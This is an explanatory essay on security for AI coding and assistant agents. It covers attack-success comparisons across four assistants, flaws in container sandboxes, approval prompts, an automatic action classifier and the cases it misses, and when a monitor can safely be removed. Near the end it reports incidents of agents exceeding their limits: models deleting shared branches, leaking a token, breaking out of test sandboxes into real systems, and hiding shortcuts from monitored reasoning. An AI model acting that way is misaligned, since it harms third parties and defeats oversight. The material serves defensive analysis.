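OpenClaw has 470 advisories and NanoClaw has two known flaws, but these counts alone are not enough to tell which is safer. Longer code tends to have more defects in total, and several other things affect how many vulnerabilities people report.

**Popularity and scrutiny** are probably the most important, as they are for bug reports. In May 2026, OpenClaw had about 366,000 stars on GitHub and nanobot about 41,000. Suwansathit and colleagues call OpenClaw an unusually visible target for security researchers, and a single coordinated audit produced its first 73 advisories. In September, the security company Trail of Bits finished another audit, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities (ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026)). OpenClaw's developers fixed all those that needed action, so the audit made the software safer even though it added to the number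 of recorded vulnerabilities.

OpenClaw's first code dates from November 2025 and nanobot's from February 2026, so researchers have had longer to find flaws in OpenClaw, but its developers have also had longer to fix them.

**Counting rules** can change a total several-fold. Many counts use CVEs, the numbered entries in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. For OpenClaw in April 2026, Li, Shu and colleagues report more than 10 published CVEs, while Pirch and colleagues report over 100. Both counts are far below the 470 advisories. Many OpenClaw vulnerabilities that GitHub tracks never get a CVE number, as Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore complained in remarks quoted by Socket. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, an undated page, lists 401 CVEs for one OpenClaw software package.

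Reports of related mistakes may also count as one or as several. Nanobot's CVE-2026-19243 covers five reports because the developers traced them all to one root cause in how nanobot checks commands (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19243*). Many of OpenClaw's 77 advisories on command rules also share a root cause, but each counts separately. vuln.today's *Nanobot* lists six CVEs but omits CVE-2026-19243 and the flaw that scored 10.0, so nanobot has at least eight.

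Counting only severe flaws doesn't remove the problem, because a flaw's severity rating can depend on the version of the scale. NanoClaw's first flaw is "critical" at 9.3 on the newest version of the standard scale but "high" at 8.8 on the previous one (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7875* (2026)). Dividing by code length doesn't help much either, because the available line counts differ. NanoClaw's two flaws come to 0.7 per thousand lines with Cohen's line count and 0.07 with the website's.

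### The same attacks on four assistants

A fairer method is to attack each system in the same way and count how often the attack works. The systems should use the same model, and the testers should report which protections they turned on. Pirch and colleagues come closest to this. They tested four assistants:

- OpenClaw with its default settings;
- NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw unmodified inside a container and filters its network traffic;
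- nanobot;
- IronClaw, a reimplementation of the OpenClaw idea in the programming language Rust, with security as its main goal.

Each of the four assistants ran in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), which the researchers restored to the same clean state before every attack. All four used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether an attack reached its goal, so the result didn't depend on what the assistant reported. The 16 attacks came either from a malicious add-on or from someone who could send the assistant messages. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three tries.

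| Aim of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | nanobot | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded commands | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reach the data of other users or add-ons | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reach the agent's own code, settings or passwords | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact outsiders | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade an audit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
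| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **11** | **7** | **7** |

Isolation can block attacks without any reduction in code. NemoClaw contains all of OpenClaw plus a wrapper, yet five attacks that worked on OpenClaw failed against NemoClaw.

Nanobot did better still, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. If the five attacks in the third row had worked without the sandbox, as they did against OpenClaw, 12 attacks would have succeeded against nanobot. More than half of its nine-attack advantage over OpenClaw may come from the sandbox. Nanobot's small size may explain some of the rest; for example, it has no security audit feature for an attacker to evade.

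Missing features also helped IronClaw, which lacked what four of the 16 attacks needed to work. Removing a feature prevents the attacks that depend on it, even if the code doesn't get shorter. But in all four assistants, one user could extract another user's data, and the agent would send messages to people it had no reason to contact. None of the assistants had any protection against these attacks, so having less code made no difference.

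The totals give equal weight to stealing a password and listing other users' accounts. The four assistants also differ in much more than length, so the test can't measure the effect of length precisely.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 205 attack cases on OpenClaw and five related products. When both products ran the model Kimi K2.5, attacks that tried to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, which is built on OpenClaw. The paper attributes the difference to KimiClaw's looser limits and to its tools, which carry a task through more steps.

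Attack success also depended on the model. In OpenClaw, attempts to send stolen data out succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini.

Neither study tested NanoClaw, so the comparison needed to test Cohen's argument is still missing. It would run OpenClaw and NanoClaw, each with and without containers, using the same model and attacks. Comparing the two assistants without containers would show the effect of NanoClaw's code and smaller feature set, and comparing each assistant with and without containers would show the effect of isolation.

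### The rest of the trusted base

NanoClaw relies on Anthropic's Agent SDK and on Docker or a similar product for its containers. How much of this outside code belongs to the trusted base depends on what the owner wants to be sure of.

| What the owner wants | What has to work |
|---|---|
| The agent can't touch files the owner hasn't shared | NanoClaw's code outside the container, the container software and the operating system |
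| Files the owner has shared stay private | All of the above, plus the Agent SDK, the model and the company that runs the model |

The SDK runs inside the container with the agent, so a flaw in the SDK alone shouldn't expose the rest of the computer. The second goal is much harder to guarantee. The SDK includes Claude Code, which makes the code involved longer than OpenClaw's entire repository. OpenClaw also depends on outside packages and a model provider, so its line count understates how much its users have to trust, too.

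A larger trusted base can still be a better one. Many more people use and inspect Docker than NanoClaw, and a container's limits don't depend on the model behaving well. According to Pirch and colleagues, moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if the separate parts have fewer privileges and the core controls how they interact with it. Otherwise, the complexity has only moved to another part of the system.

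Docker's software has also had serious flaws. Docker Sandboxes runs each AI agent in a small virtual machine, and NanoClaw can run on it. When Docker announced the partnership, it said the virtual machine would still confine an agent that broke out of its container. By mid-November 2026, Docker Sandboxes had 12 known vulnerabilities for the year, with an average severity of 6.6 (stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*).

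The most severe flaw, with a score of 9.4, affected Mac computers and let code inside the virtual machine read and change files outside the folder that the owner had shared (The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS Host Files* (2026)). As in NanoClaw's second flaw, trusted code followed a link that led out of the permitted folder. Docker had stated in its documentation since March that the product didn't follow such links. It fixed the flaw in September and has reported no attacks that used it.

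Another flaw involved a new safeguard. In September, Docker Sandboxes began asking developers to approve which internet addresses could receive their API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services. The software recorded the approved addresses but never checked them again, so after one approval, a later version of an add-on could have a key sent to a different address without a new request (The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026)). Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November.

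Fixes can be incomplete in widely used software, as they were in nanobot. Docker Engine, Docker's main container software, had a flaw in 2026 because the fix for a 2024 flaw didn't handle oversized requests properly (The Hacker News, 2026). Unneeded features can create risk in a supplier's code as well as in an agent's. Docker's security announcements for April 2026 include two flaws that let code in a container run on the owner's computer. Both were in Model Runner, a feature for running AI models locally that an owner who uses only Anthropic's models doesn't need.

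Containers still add protection despite these flaws, because an attacker who hijacks an agent inside one needs a further flaw to reach the rest of the computer. An attacker who hijacks OpenClaw with its default settings already has that access. But NanoClaw's owner has to install updates for both NanoClaw and Docker, and can't find Docker's flaws by reading NanoClaw's code.

### Removing unused code from ordinary software

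In debloating studies, unlike the studies of size and defects, researchers shorten an existing program by removing code that users don't need, then examine the effect on its security.

For their 2019 paper *Less is More*, Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis recorded which code four popular web applications ran while they used the applications' features, then removed the rest. The applications still worked, but were about 46% smaller and had half their original cyclomatic complexity. The removed code included the locations of dozens of past vulnerabilities. This directly supports Cohen's point that dormant features are a risk, although it covers only known vulnerabilities. Flaws in features that people use would have remained.

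Brown and Pande's *Is Less Really More?*, also from 2019, is more cautious. Some attacks reuse fragments of a program's own code, so many debloating studies had counted the usable fragments they removed and treated a large reduction as better security. Brown and Pande found that a program could lose a large share of its fragments and still contain all an attacker needed. Debloating sometimes even created useful new fragments, because it changed the remaining machine code. They proposed measuring what an attacker could do with the remaining fragments instead of counting them.

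Likewise, removing nine of an agent's ten tools does little to stop an attacker if the remaining one is an unrestricted shell.

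## What happens to risk when monitoring is removed

Removing an unused feature stops the attacks that depended on it, but removing a monitoring component can increase risk because that component limits the harm other parts can do. Monitoring components can also break, however, and three major outages since 2024 began in parts that companies had installed for protection or control.

### Outages that began in protective parts

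Falcon is security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Its maker, CrowdStrike, regularly sends it new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one batch of rules crashed the Windows computers that received it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the test rules and the first real ones accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's separate program for checking rules before release was also written for 21 inputs, and it approved the batch.

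A computer without Falcon wouldn't have crashed. But the mistake did so much damage because CrowdStrike didn't release the rules in stages and Falcon didn't check the length of the list before reading from it.

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full report. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a faulty quota check and released it region by region, but the code didn't run during the rollout because no policy used it yet. Then a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields.

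Google (2025) reports that its engineers recovered by bypassing the quota check with a switch Google had built in advance. Disabling a protective component was therefore the right emergency measure. The outage also disabled the service Google uses to announce outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

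Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a list of traits that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates. The software normally used about 60 traits and crashed when the list exceeded the limit of 200. Most traffic took about three hours to recover.

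| Outage | How the update went wrong | How the part failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Rules went out without a staged release | It read past the end of a list and crashed the computer | Length check, wider tests, staged releases |
| Google Cloud | Policy data reached every region within seconds | It crashed on blank fields | Gradual spread of data, and requests go through if a check fails |
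| Cloudflare | The new list spread rapidly across the whole network | It crashed on a list that was too long | Gradual releases, and a return to the last good list |

In all three cases, the main fault was in how the company updated the part and how the part failed. None of the companies announced plans to remove it. This is weak evidence that the parts are worth having, since CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sell protection. The reports also don't include the number of attacks these parts had stopped.

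Such parts still need frequent updates, because attackers keep changing their methods, and every update can introduce a mistake. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a second outage, less than three weeks after the first, that began with a change to another security tool. It affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. A fixed restriction, such as blocking an agent's access to the internet, needs far fewer updates. The outages are therefore a reason to prefer simple, fixed restrictions where they are enough.

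Designers have reason to decide in advance what happens when a check breaks. A check that fails open lets everything through, while one that fails closed blocks everything. In 2026, Cloudflare reported that its bot detection now uses the last good list and fails open if there isn't one. A website can usually tolerate a short period without bot scores. But if an agent's permission check fails open, a harmful command can take effect while the user still believes the check is working. For irreversible actions, failing closed is safer, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests.

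### What missing checks cost

The opposite problem is a system that detects an error but does nothing useful about it. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly selected 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data across many machines (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis). In 48 of these failures, which they call catastrophic, all or most users lost normal access to the system.

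In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that needn't have been serious, then handled it badly. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut the system down over a minor error | 8% |
| The developer had left it unfinished | 2% |
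| It had another mistake that running the code once would have exposed | 23% |
| It had a more complex mistake | 34% |

Deleting the error-handling code would have made little difference in a quarter of the catastrophic failures, even though that code contained the mistakes. In those cases, the code did nothing about the error except, in most cases, log it. In one HBase failure, the system tried to split a large table in two, removed the record of the old table and then failed to create the new ones. It logged the error, carried on and lost the data. Developers fixed this by making the system try again.

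Reacting too strongly to an error can be just as bad. In HDFS, a brief fault in the coordinating machine shut down every machine that stored data, because the error handler treated all errors as fatal. The developers had meant the handler to shut machines down only if they were running incompatible versions. As with the outages, the system needed a better response to the error.

The study can't show how often error handling fails, because errors the software handled correctly produced no failure reports. HECATE also found no evidence that agent components with more error handling need more maintenance.

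Yuan and colleagues then built Aspirator, a program that searches code for three of the simplest mistakes, such as an empty error handler. It would have caught the causes of more than 30% of the catastrophic failures. It also found 121 new bugs in nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. Aspirator is an extra part, but it runs before release, so a defect in it can't crash the running system. Developers who worry that monitors will cause outages can do some checking before release instead.

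### Incidents that monitoring missed

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, examined 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Satarin (2023) gives the detailed figures in a slide presentation about the study. The counts below were calculated from the percentages.

| How monitoring performed | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| It detected the incident properly | 52.0% | 79 |
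| The monitor had a bug | 10.5% | 16 |
| There was no monitor | 8.6% | 13 |
| The monitor lacked the data it needed | 8.6% | 13 |
| Monitoring couldn't have detected the incident | 4.6% | 7 |
| The cause was outside the service | 4.0% | 6 |
| Unclear | 11.8% | 18 |

Missing monitors and missing data account for 26 incidents, compared with 16 for faulty monitors. But more monitoring isn't always the best remedy. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor. The study recommends better testing for these, because it is hard to design a monitor for a bug nobody has anticipated.

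The sample includes only severe incidents with a complete written review, which excluded about 35% of the candidates. Incidents that a monitor stopped early may never have become severe enough to be included.

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 300 Microsoft services. Monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents recorded in 2022. The study also examined hundreds of cases in which monitoring had failed badly enough for engineers to repair it. In more than 40% of these cases, no relevant monitor existed. In another 30%, a monitor existed but used the wrong logic or lacked the necessary data.

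Some monitors in the same study seem like candidates for removal because engineers investigated fewer than 10% of their alerts. At a few services, more than half of the monitors were like this. Removing such a monitor does little harm if all its alerts are false. If some are genuine, it is better to make the monitor more precise, because engineers who get used to ignoring alerts will miss the real ones too.

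### How closely people read approval prompts

Many agents ask for the user's approval before running a command. Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. By June 2026, 62% of these users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

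Zechner's Pi never had confirmation prompts by default. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of one of his talks, he doesn't consider repeatedly asking users to confirm shell commands a sufficient security model for everyone.

An experiment by Anthropic supports his low opinion of the prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

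Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers as well would have caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. They caught fewer, probably because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and models to recognize. Littlewood and Rushby warned of this problem in systems with two fallible channels.

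The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with a company's database. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment shows that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but careful review of a single important request may work much better.

### An automatic reviewer

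Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans in August 2026. It handles an agent's action in these steps:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no review, because reading changes nothing and version control lets the user inspect and undo edits.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a quick filter that answers only yes or no.
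3. If the filter objects, the classifier looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. If no user is available, the program stops.

The final step fails closed. The two-stage review trades one kind of failure for another. In Anthropic's early tests, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. By the earlier break-even formula, if 0.2% of actions were harmful, the filter alone would be worth using only if a harmful action were more than about 45 times as bad as a wrongful block. With both stages, the threshold would be about 2.4 times.

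The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Results on other sets of dangerous actions vary even more.

| Test of the classifier | Size of test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | not given | 7% |
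| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of Claude going too far | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks in running software systems | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The last result comes from an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Its scenarios were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted. The agent also made many of the risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't review, so the figure reflects the classifier's limited coverage as well as its accuracy. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own cases. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

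Counting blocks doesn't show how useful the classifier is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would have almost a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure.

The classifier's value also depends on the agent's model. Anthropic commissioned a test that used hidden instructions to try to make agents do something harmful. With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded against its latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, and with auto mode they never succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and the automatic reviewer in Codex cut the attacks' success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. A developer who tested only the Claude models might have concluded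 that an automatic reviewer was unnecessary.

Even when a system benefits from having a monitor, the monitor itself can benefit from simplicity, which supports the advocates of simple design. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic added these, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude went too far. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to make a bad action sound reasonable.

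### Where the risk goes

In one case from Anthropic's internal log, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code server. A branch is a separate line of work on a project that colleagues may depend on. The table shows what would happen to a similar delete command under several replacements for the approval prompt.

| In place of the prompt | What happens to the command | Where the risk goes |
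|---|---|---|
| A container that holds a password for the server | It succeeds, because the server is outside the container | Credentials |
| A container without the password | It fails | Configuration, since somebody has to keep the password out |
| An automatic classifier | It fails if the classifier decides that the user didn't ask for it | The classifier's judgement |
| Nothing | It succeeds if the agent has access | The agent's judgement, then later clean-up |

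Isolation works whether or not the model behaves well. Anthropic calls it safe but demanding to maintain, because each new ability needs its own settings, and access to the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. Users are likely to grant more access as they find more uses for the agent, so a container that starts out restrictive may not stay that way. These gaps, like the flaws in Docker Sandboxes, are hard to notice until something goes wrong.

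Credentials can undo the benefit of isolation, as in the earlier example of a mailbox shared with a NanoClaw agent. Limiting what each credential can do is often the simplest remedy. A read-only token for the shared code would have prevented the deletion without a prompt or a classifier.

A classifier model that judges an agent's actions is easier to set up than a container, because it can consider actions that nobody wrote a rule for. But the classifier and the agent may make the same mistakes if both models come from the same company. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments for agents in auto mode.

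Clean-up can be a reasonable plan for reversible mistakes. For example, a colleague may have a copy of a deleted branch. But the same log also records Claude uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer can cancel the token, but that won't undo anything another person has already done with it. Clean-up also depends on somebody noticing the problem, so a developer who removes approval prompts has more reason to keep good logs.

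These choices can be combined. An agent could edit files freely in a container, use a read-only token for the shared code, and need a person's approval to publish anything. The user would see far fewer prompts than if the agent asked about every command, and would be more likely to pay attention to them.

### Relying on one boundary

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

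Isolation was supposed to make these tests safe. When it failed, the main protection left was the models' own judgement, which also failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

The mistake that opened the boundary also weakened the models' caution, because it meant they had been given a false description of their surroundings. A model told that it is attacking a simulated company has less reason to stop. A developer who counted isolation and the model's caution as independent safeguards would have greatly underestimated the risk of both failing.

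Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *Agent harness engineering* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) describes a July incident in which test agents from a leading AI lab escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The article argues that as models become more capable, developers should enforce permissions and sandboxing in the infrastructure around them.

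A second boundary could be quite small. Before each test, a script could try to reach an outside address and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeded. During the test, a separate machine could monitor outgoing traffic and cut the connection if it detected any. Neither would need to interpret the agent's actions. The script would add only a few lines to the harness, but it would check that the test environment was isolated, which the safety of the whole test depended on.

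### Fewer visible problems

A monitor can also become less useful without anyone removing it. Some developers watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning.

Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hiding more of its shortcuts. The 61% fall doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

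Training a model not to mention its shortcuts can distort the record of its behavior, as can removing a monitor. To tell whether an agent has improved, a developer needs evidence that neither change affects, such as the files the agent altered, the messages it sent or the state of a database after each task.

### Parts that Anthropic removed

Some parts of a harness become unnecessary. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes simplifying a harness that builds whole applications over several hours. The harness used one agent to plan the application, another to write it and a third to test it.

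Anthropic removed two parts of its harness as its models improved. The first restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fresh context and notes on the work so far, because the model tended to finish too early when a conversation grew long. Anthropic dropped the restarts with Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly didn't have this problem. The second part divided the work into short stages called sprints. Anthropic dropped those with Claude Opus 4.6, which could organize a long job well enough without them.

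Anthropic kept the planning agent because the coding agent attempted too little without it. It also kept the testing agent, but had it check the work at the end instead of after each sprint. Anthropic found the testing agent worth the cost when a task was too hard for the model to do reliably alone, and unnecessary for easier tasks.

Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness by cutting many parts at once. The smaller harness didn't match the original's performance, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered. The company then removed one part at a time and compared the results.

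This supports removing parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, but it is weak evidence about removing safeguards. The restarts and sprints were not there to block harmful actions, and comparing finished applications would quickly show whether the model still needed them. The effects of removing a safeguard might not appear for months. Anthropic simplified one harness and, in the same year, added a substantial monitoring component to another by replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier.

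### A removal test

The evidence suggests a way to decide whether to remove a monitoring component.

1. **Name the harm it is meant to prevent.** Ask who would notice that harm if the part were gone. If the answer is nobody, a quiet month after removal proves nothing.

2. **Find out whether the part itself is the problem.** The three outages came mostly from careless updates and bad responses to errors. If a part causes trouble for those reasons, try staged updates and a better failure mode before removing it.

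3. **Measure what it catches.** Plant dangerous actions in a safe environment, as Anthropic did with its testers, and run the agent with and without the part. Counting the alerts from normal use isn't enough, because they may be false alarms.

4. **Say where the risk will go, and test the replacement.** If a container will replace approval prompts, list every credential and network connection inside it. Then check that the replacement doesn't depend on the same assumption as the safeguards that remain.

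5. **Stop the part from blocking before removing it.** For a while, let it record what it would have blocked while the agent works in an environment where people can undo mistakes. Somebody should then sort these records into real dangers and false alarms.

6. **Remove one part at a time, and keep a way to restore it.** Google recovered faster because it had built a switch before it needed one. The same kind of switch can turn a safeguard back on.

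7. **Repeat the test when the model, tools or permissions change.** A safeguard that did nothing for one model may prevent many attacks on another.

The third step needs a large enough sample. If a replacement catches all of 50 planted actions, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 6% of such actions. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this limit approximately. By the same rule, after 300 ordinary actions without harm, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 1% are harmful. The rate in the earlier illustration was 0.2%, so an agent could easily complete 300 actions without harm, with or without a monitor.

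Applied to the parts discussed here, the test gives different answers.

| Part | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for edits in a folder under version control | Remove | The user can inspect and undo the edits |
| Approval for every shell command | Replace | The paid testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and a classifier or container can do better |
| Approval for rare actions that nobody can undo | Keep | There are few prompts, and clean-up won't help |
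| An alert that engineers almost never investigate | Repair or remove | It may be hiding genuine problems among false alarms |
| A block on internet access during dangerous tests | Keep, and check that it works | The 2026 incidents followed when such a boundary failed |
| Context restarts for a model that no longer needs them | Remove | Task results will reveal a mistake quickly |

Pi fails the fourth step if its user runs it without the container that Zechner recommends or any substitute. It can pass if the user runs it in a container with few credentials and no valuable data. Pi's code is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from its size which case applies.
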